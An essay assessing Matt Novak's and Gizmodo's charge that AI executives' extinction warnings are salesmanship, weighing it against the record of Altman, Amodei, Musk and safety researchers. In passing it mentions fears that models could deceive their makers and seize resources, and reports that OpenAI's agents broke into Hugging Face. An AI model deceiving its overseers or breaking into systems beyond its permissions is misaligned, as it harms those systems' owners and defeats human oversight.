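# Matt Novak on AI doom warnings as hype

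## Matt Novak's work and the warnings he writes about

Matt Novak is a technology journalist at Gizmodo, a news and opinion site, and writes Paleofuture, a blog about how people in the past imagined the future. In *Florida Man Wants OpenAI to Stop New Models Until We Figure Out* (2026), he wrote that when the leading AI companies ask governments to regulate them for humanity's sake, it feels "a bit like an effort to skirt accountability" for products they design. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*, published that April, makes a harsher charge. It describes the executives' AI doom warnings (public statements that AI could kill everyone or end civilisation) as "as much a sales tactic as they were an earnest prediction". Copies of that article in circulation carry no author's name, so the charge can be attributed only to Gizmodo, not to Novak. It comes close to calling the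 warnings hype, meaning claims that make AI seem more powerful or important than the evidence supports, often to attract money or attention. AI-safety advocates, who believe advanced AI could cause catastrophe and work to prevent it, dispute this reading, partly because some of the people giving the warnings have nothing to sell. Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher who left Google DeepMind in September 2026, wrote, "I earnestly believe that AI has the potential to kill us all", as Wright reported in *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* (2026).

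### Paleofuture

Novak started the blog in January 2007 for a writing class at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It drew 30,000 hits in its first two weeks, according to *Future shock*, a profile published by the university. A newspaper profile from about a year later, which Novak reposted and which is now on Gizmodo as *What the Future Didn’t Bring*, calls him, then 24, an accidental expert. Smithsonian magazine later took on the blog. That work, along with columns for BBC Future and The Daily, allowed him to leave his job at a Minneapolis marketing firm and write full time.

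Novak studies how earlier generations imagined the future, from flying cars, jet packs and meal pills to whole societies, good and bad. He told the interviewer in Education Futures' *Matt Novak takes us on a Paleofuture look into our hopes* that most of the material dates from between the later nineteenth century and 2000. He works from things he has collected, including comic strips, press photographs, toy ray guns and handwritten letters from futurists such as Buckminster Fuller. He treats old predictions mainly as evidence about the people who made them. When he brought the blog to Gizmodo in May 2013, he wrote that yesterday's futures give "the most honest look at any given generation's greatest hopes and darkest fears" and might, with luck, also offer some insight into what is coming.

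Paleofuture became Novak's only project for a time when it moved to Gizmodo. In *The Paleofuture Blog Has Moved to Gizmodo*, his notice to Smithsonian's readers, he said he would give up his other two columns and remain the blog's sole author. He stayed for ten years, until Gizmodo laid him off in January 2023. In *Goodbye and Thank You From Matt Novak* (2023), he told readers that the archive would remain at Paleofuture.com, alongside a subscription service. He thought the site was set apart by its freedom to "call bullshit in plain language whenever necessary", and he hoped readers who never found him unbiased would still call him accurate.

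Novak later returned to Gizmodo. Bunk's *Matt Novak*, an author page on a site that gathers writing about American history, lists a Gizmodo article of his from March 2024, and Gizmodo's staff page names him as a reporter on technology news. He still writes about his old subject. In the summer of 2026, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz posted a video of 1990s schoolchildren predicting how people would use computers. The whole video was generated by Flux 3, an image and video model from a company in which the firm had announced an investment. Novak's article on the episode, *A16Z Brags That Its AI Is Great for Poisoning the Internet* (2026), complains that the video fakes the kind of record he has spent his career collecting.

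### The robot that would kill music

One of Novak's better-known finds is an advertisement warning that robots would destroy music, which ran in the Jefferson City Post-Tribune in Missouri on 24 November 1930. The blog kottke.org shared it in August 2010 in a post called *The real Turing test*, crediting Novak and praising his eye for images in old periodicals that nobody had indexed.

The American Federation of Musicians paid for the advertisement. Cinemas in the silent era had employed live musicians to accompany films, but synchronised sound made them unnecessary after *The Jazz Singer* in 1927. In 1930 the union set up the Music Defense League to campaign against recorded music, as Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* recounts. The robot in the drawing stood for the soundtrack, since nobody was building a machine to sit in the orchestra pit. Another of the union's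 advertisements, which ran in about 600 newspapers, showed a robot brutally plucking a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. Time's *Weber v. Robots*, a report from the period, gives the union president's estimate that 10,000 musicians were already out of work.

That president, Joseph Weber, predicted that soon "the only living thing around a motion picture house" would be the person selling tickets, and that the public would tire of mechanical music and want the real thing back. He also insisted that the union objected only to machines that debased the art for profit, not to scientific progress itself. Gizmodo's *In the 1930s Robots Were Killing the Music Industry* reprints his words and drily adds that automated kiosks have since replaced the ticket seller too.

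Weber was largely right about the jobs. Live accompaniment disappeared from cinemas, and thousands of players lost their work, as Bunk's *Culture / Art History* notes. He was wrong about the audience, which never tired of the soundtrack, and music did not die. The warning was half correct, even though it came from people with a direct financial interest in its being believed.

Gizmodo's *Robots Will Kill Music*, the Paleofuture post that carried the advertisement, focused less on whether the prediction came true than on its resemblance to a current one. It suggested that the "robot" of 2010 was the internet. The writer Andrew Keen was then accusing YouTube and similar sites of putting hardworking people out of jobs, and the post objected to the "fearmongering" in his argument. Paleofuture usually works this way, pairing a present-day claim about technology with an earlier version so that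 readers can notice how much of the wording has survived.

Past predictions have been both too hopeful and too gloomy. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Most Ridiculous Lie*, another article whose copies lack a byline, gives examples of both. In 1967 the broadcaster Walter Cronkite told American viewers about a government report that projected a 30-hour working week and month-long holidays by the year 2000. Neither arrived. In 1959 Parade magazine had imagined that robots would do all the work and people would die of boredom, with suicides soaring and governments withering away. That did not happen either. Popular pictures from the 1930s had shown robots drinking and assaulting women as well as taking jobs. These failures give some reason to distrust confident forecasts, hopeful or gloomy, but they are no guide to whether a particular forecast will be wrong, or in which direction. Novak's September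 2026 article makes its case about the AI companies without appealing to the history of prediction.

### The executives' warnings

The warnings began before most of the companies were founded. In October 2014, nine years before he founded the AI company xAI, Elon Musk said that with artificial intelligence "we are summoning the demon". Wright (2026) collects this remark and several other early ones in *The Doomsday Warnings AI CEOs Gave When They First Founded Their Companies*.

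The most quoted of these warnings is Sam Altman's. He made it onstage at a technology conference in June 2015, when he was running the start-up investor Y Combinator, about six months before he co-founded OpenAI. "I think AI will probably, like most likely," he said, "sort of lead to the end of the world." In the meantime, he added, "there will be great companies created with serious machine learning". The full remark reads like a joke, and the fillers do not suggest that he was making a forecast. But in a blog post that February, Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

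Dario Amodei's early public statements were much more cautious. He was vice-president of research at OpenAI until December 2020, when he left to co-found Anthropic with his sister Daniela. In the spring of 2022 he told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, that AI "could be some kind of threat to humanity". Wright records that he placed that threat in the long term and said only that the argument for it seemed "at least potentially legitimate to us".

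Altman made his "lights-out" remark in January 2023, some weeks after the release of ChatGPT, in a live interview for StrictlyVC, a newsletter and events business for venture investors. Asked about the best and worst that AI could bring, he said the good case was so good that describing it made a person sound crazy. "The bad case," he said, adding that he thought it important to say so, "is, like, lights-out for all of us." He also said he was more worried in the near term about accidental misuse than about a machine that wakes up and decides to be evil. People often repeat the "lights-out" phrase without the rest, and sometimes misquote it. Gizmodo's April article reports that ChatGPT, when asked what Altman had said on Joe Rogan's podcast, first denied that he had ever appeared on it, then supplied a quotation ending "lights-out wrong". The article's writer could not find that quotation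 in the episode's transcript.

Altman published a more considered version within weeks. "A misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world," he wrote in February 2023, adding that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in the technology could do so too. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined name for AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and a misaligned system is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Altman's point about autocratic regimes matters as much as the first, because it turns a warning about the technology into a reason for building it. If someone is going to have superintelligence, the reasoning goes, it is better that it not be a dictatorship. Gizmodo's article points out the same step in his argument.

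On May 16, 2023, Altman told a United States Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and he asked for regulation. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Altman and Amodei signed it, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. More than 350 people had signed it by the time it appeared, and many of them did not run AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, were at the top of the list. Hinton had left Google earlier that month to speak freely about the dangers.

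The sentence concerns what researchers call existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. It gives no probability, date or remedy, so people who agreed about little else could sign it. Some signatories gave numbers elsewhere. Later in 2023, Amodei put the chance of things going "really quite catastrophically wrong" at between 10% and 25%. Such a figure is called p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Wright points out that these are personal guesses and that there is no agreed way to calculate them. In July 2023, OpenAI as a company used similar language when it announced a new research team, writing that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction".

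Amodei's fullest warning is "The Adolescence of Technology", a long essay he published in January 2026. The title comes from Carl Sagan's *Contact*, in which a scientist wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power," Amodei wrote, and he was far from sure that society, its politics and its technology were mature enough to handle it. (Gizmodo quotes this passage as something he told Axios, a news site that had covered the essay.) He discussed five dangers: AI systems that act against their makers' wishes, individuals who use AI to build biological weapons, governments or companies that use it to seize power, mass unemployment, and the unforeseen effects of very rapid change.

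The essay is much less fatalistic than the sentence people quote from it. Amodei thought the odds were good if people acted decisively and carefully, and he warned against "doomerism", a term he used for thinking about AI risk quasi-religiously as well as for believing that doom is certain. In ordinary use, a doomer is someone who expects AI catastrophe, and the label is usually dismissive. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, used it that way in April 2026, about a week after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. He told the San Francisco Standard that doomers have "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity" and that some of what people were saying about AI was "not necessarily responsible". Gizmodo replied that the executives had been the doomers themselves, "at least when it was convenient".

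By September the companies were again asking for regulation in the name of human safety, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic over what he described as the industry's recklessness. On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without proper guardrails. In his motion, he treats the company's own statements about existential risk as an admission. OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models. Novak made his remark about accountability while reporting on this motion.

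## What Novak argues

Novak's signed articles from the summer and autumn of 2026 mostly attack what AI executives promise, and his usual target is Elon Musk. The argument that the warnings are salesmanship comes from Gizmodo's unsigned April article. Novak may have written that one too, but the evidence is too weak to attribute its argument to him. Its writer claims to have "argued before" that Musk's vision of government-funded abundance is ridiculous, which fits Gizmodo's 2025 article on Musk's "most ridiculous lie". Novak linked to the 2025 article in August 2026, but he introduced it as something "we" at Gizmodo had written, which any colleague could say, and copies of that article also lack a byline.

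### Musk's promises

*Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* (2026) covers Musk's July 2026 interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. Musk said that AI would exceed human intelligence within five years and that humans would no longer be in charge of the world within ten. The second forecast would be a doom warning from most people, but Musk offered it as part of a cheerful picture in which "money won't matter in 2036" and people work only as a hobby. When Beddoes asked where everyone's high income would come from, Musk said the Treasury should simply send out cheques. She objected that this would cause inflation, and he replied that robots would produce so much that prices would fall. Novak thought the answers "didn't really stand up to any scrutiny". He added that friendlier interviewers, especially podcasters, never press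 Musk for specifics.

Musk's reply about inflation has some merit, since prices do tend to fall when output grows faster than the supply of money. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* sets out the same reasoning and notes that Altman has also backed a guaranteed income. But this doesn't settle who would receive the money or who would make the owners of the robots share it. Novak addresses those questions in *Elon Musk* (2026), an August article about Musk's complaint that ancient Rome handed out free bread. A guaranteed income, he wrote, "can only be achieved through political means, not technological". He points out that automation in 2026 would astonish an American of 1826, yet public health insurance and food aid exist because governments created them. He also doubts Musk's credibility, since Musk spent part of 2025 cutting the federal government and wrongly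 forecast that Tesla would build about 10,000 humanoid robots that year.

The political point is the stronger half of the case because it would hold even if the robots did everything Musk expects. Musk is hostile to welfare, so he is unlikely to push for a guaranteed income, but a later government could still pay one.

Novak made a related complaint on 3 August in *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk’s AI Graph Means* (2026). Musk had posted a chart of blue bars rising from July 2023 to July 2026, with the words "AI is a supersonic tsunami". The chart had no vertical axis, so readers could not tell whether the bars stood for spending, data centres or model abilities. In October, Anthropic barred users from repeatedly treating its models cruelly, and Musk wrote that cruelty to something that believes it is in pain "is not ok". In *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans* (2026),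 Novak contrasted that concern with the harm he thinks Musk's budget cuts did to people.

Of these, Novak's remark about accountability, from his September report on the Florida motion, is the closest to the April charge. He accuses the companies of talking about humanity while they dodge responsibility for the products they already sell, but he does not accuse them of trying to attract business.

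### The attack on Altman's home

Violence prompted the April article. About a week before it appeared, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who allegedly then went to OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Police said he was carrying an anti-AI document, and Gizmodo cites a Wall Street Journal report that he had called for "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of murdering the head of UnitedHealthcare. A Fortune headline on 14 April quoted the suspect's manifesto, in which he wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, "I must lead by example". Two days after the first attack, two people reportedly fired a gun near the house. Police had released the initial suspects in that incident and were still investigating when Gizmodo published. Altman posted a photograph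 of his husband and child, hoping to dissuade the next attacker.

Chris Lehane of OpenAI gave his interview about irresponsible talk that same week. He said such ideas "do have consequences". He divided people into those who expect AI to bring abundance and leisure and those he called doomers, and he thought the industry needed to explain much better why AI would be good for people and their families.

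Novak found Lehane's objection hard to take from a company whose chief executive had been talking about the end of the world since 2015. The headline says the executives are "playing with fire", and the subheading says "dangerous rhetoric" has been out of control for years. The charge of hypocrisy against OpenAI is fair, because Lehane was objecting to a kind of talk that his own employer had helped make respectable. It is less clear that the executives' words contributed to the attack. The police account suggests that Moreno-Gama feared AI as an existential threat, but the article offers no evidence that he got the idea from Altman rather than from one of the many other people who hold it.

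Novak also thinks the executives have changed their message. They were doomers while it was convenient, and now they want the public to look only at the benefits, "so far, with little to show". That describes Lehane well enough but fits Amodei badly, since his long essay on the dangers was only three months old and the article quotes from it. The change didn't last at OpenAI, either. By mid-September Altman was describing "two ways AI progress could go very badly", as Scribner (2026) reported in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, also treats the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic as sources of new warnings. September could be called convenient too, since a researcher's resignation was all over the news, but then any timing would count as convenient and the charge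 would no longer depend on when the executives spoke.

### The sales pitch and its buyers

In the central sentence of the April article, Novak writes that it was clear from the start that the warnings were "as much a sales tactic as they were an earnest prediction". He thereby concedes that they were at least partly sincere, and he never takes that back. He also uses the phrase "it was clear" in place of evidence. The article contains no internal memo and no account from a customer or investor who put money in because of a warning.

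Instead of such evidence, Novak describes the executives' conduct. They went to Congress "practically begging for regulation, all while hawking their wares to the government". Later, on job losses, he adds that they tell the government to do something while lobbying it to leave them alone. Only the lobbying would contradict their calls for regulation. An aircraft maker can sell planes to the air force and still want strict aviation rules, and nobody would think its safety warnings false because of the sales. A company that publicly asks for rules and privately lobbies against them is acting in bad faith, but the article cites no bill, no meeting and no company that did both. One case it reports is awkward for its argument. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after Amodei refused to drop protections against the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons,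 so the company lost a government customer by keeping its guardrails.

Novak identifies the buyers only when his Gizmodo article turns to jobs. He argues that executives can advertise a product by saying it will take people's work away because they are pitching to investors, government and the managers who buy software for companies, rather than to the public. This is the most persuasive passage in the article. An employer who hears that software can do the work of a department may hope to save on wages, and an investor may hope for a share of the savings. Novak's example of an executive who forecasts unemployment while promising that the government will sort it out is Musk, who had just proposed federal cheques as the remedy.

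The list of buyers fits the extinction warnings less well, though readers tend to apply it to them too. A firm has an obvious use for software that replaces staff, but none for software that might kill everyone, and a warning of that kind could just as easily lead to lawsuits and regulation. The warning helps sales only if buyers reason that anything dangerous enough to end the world must also be very good at office work. Investors or a defence ministry might well reason like that, but the April article doesn't spell out this step.

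The warnings could also be aimed at other audiences. In the same month, Fortune (2026) discussed an investigation by the reporters Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into whether Altman's talk of safety was a pose, first to win early funding from Musk and later to attract and keep talented researchers. If so, the warnings would promote OpenAI to people who already feared AI, and they would not need to infer anything about its products.

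Novak argues that the executives, whom he calls unelected oligarchs, also promote AI as inevitable, telling the public that it can do nothing to stop the technology and must adjust to the loss of jobs. Asking for regulation seems inconsistent with that message, because a government that can regulate a technology can presumably also slow it down.

### The dilemma

In the April article, Novak quotes Altman's 2015 line about the end of the world and gives readers two options. They can dismiss Altman as unserious and assume that nothing needs doing, or they can believe the executives, in which case they have to ask what to do about people who are building such a thing. Novak first cites *Terminator 2*, in which Sarah Connor sets out to kill the researcher behind a murderous AI, finds that she cannot, and gets his help in destroying the technology instead. He then argues that anyone who testified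 to having made a tool that could end the world should leave the room in handcuffs, an idea he heard third-hand and attributes to someone unknown. He asks why the government tinkers with light rules instead of jailing the executives "for making terrorist threats".

The jail version of the argument is weak. Altman was not making a threat, because he was describing an outcome he said he wanted to avoid. He also did not testify that he had built a doomsday weapon. He told the senators that the technology could "go quite wrong", and the gravest warnings concern systems that did not yet exist. If the warnings are true, they are a reason to stop building such systems, which is a milder and more serious proposal than arrest.

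The option of dismissing Altman is also flawed, because a reader can think him unserious and still believe other people who say AI is dangerous. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* takes roughly this position, arguing that AI risks many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not extinction is among them, and that private companies should not hold that much power over the human future.

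The companies say they build what they fear because a rival would build it anyway. The April article includes Altman's 2023 version of this argument, about an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence, but the writer says only that Altman has "tried to claim" it and doesn't discuss it further. Musk has given a version for his own company. In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (2026), Landymore reports that Musk explained why the company had to build powerful AI before others did, but Landymore could make no sense of the explanation.

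The answer deserves more consideration than it gets. A sincere person could build a technology they dread if their company's withdrawal would leave the danger as great as before and a less careful company would take its place. Both conditions are hard to check, however, and each company has a strong motive to believe that it is the more careful one. Each company that races to beat the others also helps make the first condition true, because it is one of the rivals the others cite. And the answer explains only why a single company does not stop alone. It gives no reason why a government, or several governments under a treaty, should not stop them all.

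Some people accept the second option and ask for exactly that. In late November 2026 a protester using the name Elliot Callender went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) lists the protester's demands, which include that Anthropic stop training AI and put at least 80% of its "cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty". A treaty is the right thing to ask for if the rival is the obstacle. Some researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also believe that AI has crossed a critical threshold and that all training of new models should halt, according to an Axios report summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026). These people take the April article's question seriously and have an answer to it. Florida's attorney general had by then put a version of the question to a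 court, using OpenAI's own warnings against the company.

A company can also slow down without stopping entirely. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and the model's alignment with its makers' intentions. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company might extend it in January. Wright (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* that critics still questioned the company's motives. Six weeks is a short time, but a company that can pause that long while its rivals carry on has at least some freedom that people who cite pressure from rivals tend to deny.

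### Helping sales, meaning to, and exaggerating

The word "hype" combines three claims about the warnings: that they help the companies sell, that the executives intend them to, and that they overstate what AI can do. Any of these can be true without the others. An honest and accurate warning might bring in investors. An executive might issue a warning purely to raise money and turn out to be right, just as the musicians' union of 1930 had a stake in its warning and was right about the jobs. And an exaggerated warning might scare customers off.

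In Gizmodo, Novak calls the warnings a tactic, which amounts to claiming outright that the hype is intentional. He takes for granted that the tactic works. He never claims that the warnings are exaggerated. His doubts are about the benefits of AI and about ChatGPT, which got Altman's own words wrong. On jobs, he says that employers sometimes blame AI for layoffs because it makes a "convenient excuse", but he grants in the next sentence that AI is now good enough at white-collar work to disrupt the labour market. So he can consider a claim both self-serving and partly true. His question about why the state does not stop Altman also leaves open that the warnings may be true, since there would be little point in asking it if they were known to be empty.

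Readers who come away believing that doom talk inflates the apparent power of AI have probably supplied that from elsewhere. Three later essays come much closer to it:

- Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings can double as advertising for the technology's "extraordinary power". His title leaves room for the warnings to be true.
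- Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). By his account, insiders who warn of extinction mean that their work is "maximally important and demands unprecedented investment". He calls the extinction story a fantasy that distracts from damage AI is already doing.
- For Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, tales of escaping AI agents win press coverage and impress investors, while the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies.

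Novak discusses AI capability in some of his signed work. He mocked a chart that measured nothing, and in July 2025 he questioned talk of chatbots being on the verge of scientific discoveries. In both cases he was doubting boasts about AI, and it takes a further inference to conclude that he also doubts the warnings.

Novak's April article also targets only executives. Zeteo, the news site that published Marx's essay, paired it with an argument by the AI researcher Nate Soares that the threat is real. A week earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and written of his colleagues' fears, "This is not a marketing stunt", in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Novak could not have answered Coxon, whose post came five months after the article, but independent people had already given warnings by April. The article mentions the 2023 statement on extinction only as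 a letter that Altman "signed onto", and leaves out signatories such as Geoffrey Hinton, who had no AI company to promote.

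## Were the warnings sincere or a sales tactic?

Critics call this kind of talk "criti-hype", a term that predates ChatGPT. Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined it in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". The critic accepts a company's boast about its product but presents it as a threat. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* gives an example from social media. Many people believed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to swing the Brexit vote and the 2016 American election. The journalist Joseph Bernstein pointed out that their alarm supported Facebook's sales pitch, since advertisers want to buy a machine that can change anyone's mind.

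Critics can spread criti-hype sincerely, because their mistake is believing too much of the hype. The term therefore applies only loosely to executives who warn about products they sell.

### The case for a sales motive

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin that researchers describe AI models as having goals because that language predicts the models' behaviour well. They then start treating the goals as real causes that could lead a machine to deceive its makers and seize resources. Seymour thinks the doom story depends on that slip. It also supports the companies' argument about less careful rivals.

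Yet he doesn't doubt that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, believe their own warnings. Seymour was harsher on X, where he called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and said the "techbros" had pushed it for a decade "as a PR game". Leigh Phillips quotes that post in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), a reply from the left in Jacobin. The essay's version is easier to defend because it doesn't require hundreds of researchers to be lying.

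The journalist Brian Merchant calls the practice "doom marketing". In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) argues that the warnings impress a product's power on investors, partners, consumers and the state. Newport finds the warnings just as irritating but raises an objection in *Dear AI Companies*. He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. Ford would sell fewer trucks. Merchant could fairly reply that a machine would have to be clever to outwit humanity, whereas a truck that catches fire need not be good at towing.

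Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid addressing the harms AI already does. She finds the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing in both parties when the warnings returned. Her argument is about the warnings' effects, which look mixed at best for the companies that September. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were planning a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI research until strict national safety rules were in place. Merchant, who is confident that AI will not exterminate anyone, thinks the extinction story may even help the movement against the industry.

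Lobbying is better evidence of bad faith than timing. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety rules on developers of the most expensive AI models. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Altman had asked the United States Senate for regulation little more than a year earlier. OpenAI argued that such rules belonged at the federal level, and a company can oppose one bill without opposing them all. Still, OpenAI warned in public and then fought the first serious attempt to bind it. Anthropic, by contrast, told Newsom after legislators amended the bill that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

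The episode is hard to reconcile with another popular theory, regulatory capture, in which large companies stoke fear to win rules that only they can afford to follow. Companies with that plan probably wouldn't have fought so hard against rules. A wish to avoid regulation explains OpenAI's conduct better.

### The safety advocates' reply

The blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest answer on motive in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He calls all the sales theories "clearly false". Some of his evidence is very good, but it doesn't support a claim that strong.

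He first points out that in October 2013 Dario Amodei took part in a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest AI-safety advocates, about how to handle the risk from superintelligence. The record runs to 62 pages. Amodei had no job in the technology industry at the time, and Anthropic would not exist for another seven years. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he worked mainly on safety and hoped to get rival organisations to cooperate. His interest in the subject therefore predates his guarded remarks of 2022.

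The dates are weaker evidence of sincerity for Altman, whose best-known early warnings came only months before he co-founded OpenAI. An early belief also doesn't guarantee a pure motive later, since someone can hold a view for years and then find that it has become good for business.

Alexander argues that people without a company to promote are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented work at major AI conferences. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of control over humanity's future, at 10% or higher. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, both now campaign about the danger. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander describes Hinton as unaffiliated, which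 has been true only since he left Google in 2023, but if anything his leaving makes him more credible.

Independent critics can engage in criti-hype too, however. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blames the "nominally independent" doomers for persuading Washington that language models would change the world. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he suggests that this may partly explain why the Pentagon pressed Anthropic so hard over its guardrails. If he is right, talk of AI's power created demand from a government buyer. But by Marcus's account, Altman signed the contract, while Anthropic, the company best known for its warnings, lost out.

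Most heads of the largest technology companies played down the danger of AI, which suggests that doom talk was not good for the technology business in general. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018, and in 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021) describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings because he feared lawmakers would think companies like Facebook were about to do harm.

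A defender of the sales reading can reply that those companies already had profitable products, while a young AI laboratory could raise money only with a story about the future. That reply works for Meta and Amazon but much less well for Nvidia, whose chips train most of the leading models and whose value rose roughly eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Hardly any company gains more when people believe AI is powerful, yet Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a New Yorker writer in 2023 that the technology was no different from a microwave oven.

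### Coxon's resignation

Coxon posted his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He wrote that the companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger backed him publicly and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called the account "broadly accurate".

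*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists several others who had left with similar warnings. They include Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies also signed a letter asking the government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development.

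Resignations are the safety advocates' best evidence of sincerity, because some of the people who left stood to lose money. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million. But these sacrifices show only that the people who left were sincere, which Seymour grants anyway. Though Coxon could also report what his former colleagues believed, his sacrifice isn't evidence that Altman was sincere.

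Many people doubt even the researchers' sincerity. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, accepts that they mean what they say and blames the doubt on their manner. He complains that Hubinger mentioned human extinction in the tone of someone sharing a fun fact about the office. Nobody doubts the Stop AI protesters who chained themselves to OpenAI's gates. Wennerberg guesses that safety researchers have trained themselves to stay calm about the subject. Plenty of doctors do the same, so a calm voice is poor evidence of insincerity. The researchers' decision to stay in their jobs is harder to reconcile with their warnings, and they defend it by arguing that the work will go ahead with or without them.

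### What the record shows about Altman

If the warnings were only a pitch, executives would probably drop them in private. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public an email that Altman sent him in May 2015, about seven months before the company's launch. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was coming anyway, someone other than Google should get there first. He added that the project would support all regulation. So he was making the argument about rivals in private before he had a company to defend. The email is still weak evidence of sincerity, because Musk already feared AI and had money to give, and this was the message most likely to interest him. OpenAI also later opposed the California bill, despite Altman's promise to support all regulation.

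A 2017 dispute at OpenAI shows why it makes little sense to assign one motive to a whole company. Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed preventing a catastrophic arms race by forming a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley remembered Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, repeatedly responding with questions about raising money, and "How do we win?" Both men were discussing the same danger, but only Brockman seems to have been thinking about sales.

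Altman's public tone changed quickly in late summer 2026. On a podcast in August, he complained that AI builders had spent years talking about extinction and lost jobs and had not "as a field done a very good job" of explaining AI's benefits. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* reports that he wanted to talk about "more power and personal freedom" instead. On 2 September, he told Axios that the next models would be "sobering for everybody" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

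*Sam Altman's sobering siren* (Allen, 2026) records a warning and a product preview in the same conversation. OpenAI was expected to release its Astra model within days, and Altman asked people to "take our word for it" that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming. This is a strong example of what Merchant describes. Yet Altman also said "I don't want to go too doomer here" and insisted that things had gone well so far, which fits poorly with the idea that he was using fear to sell the product.

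OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, before either interview, so the danger had probably changed little between them. The difference in tone may have more to do with the audience. The August podcast was about building businesses, while in September he was on his way to address a summit of technology ministers. The two messages are compatible, since a technology can be both dangerous and badly explained, but they suggest that he chooses which one to stress.

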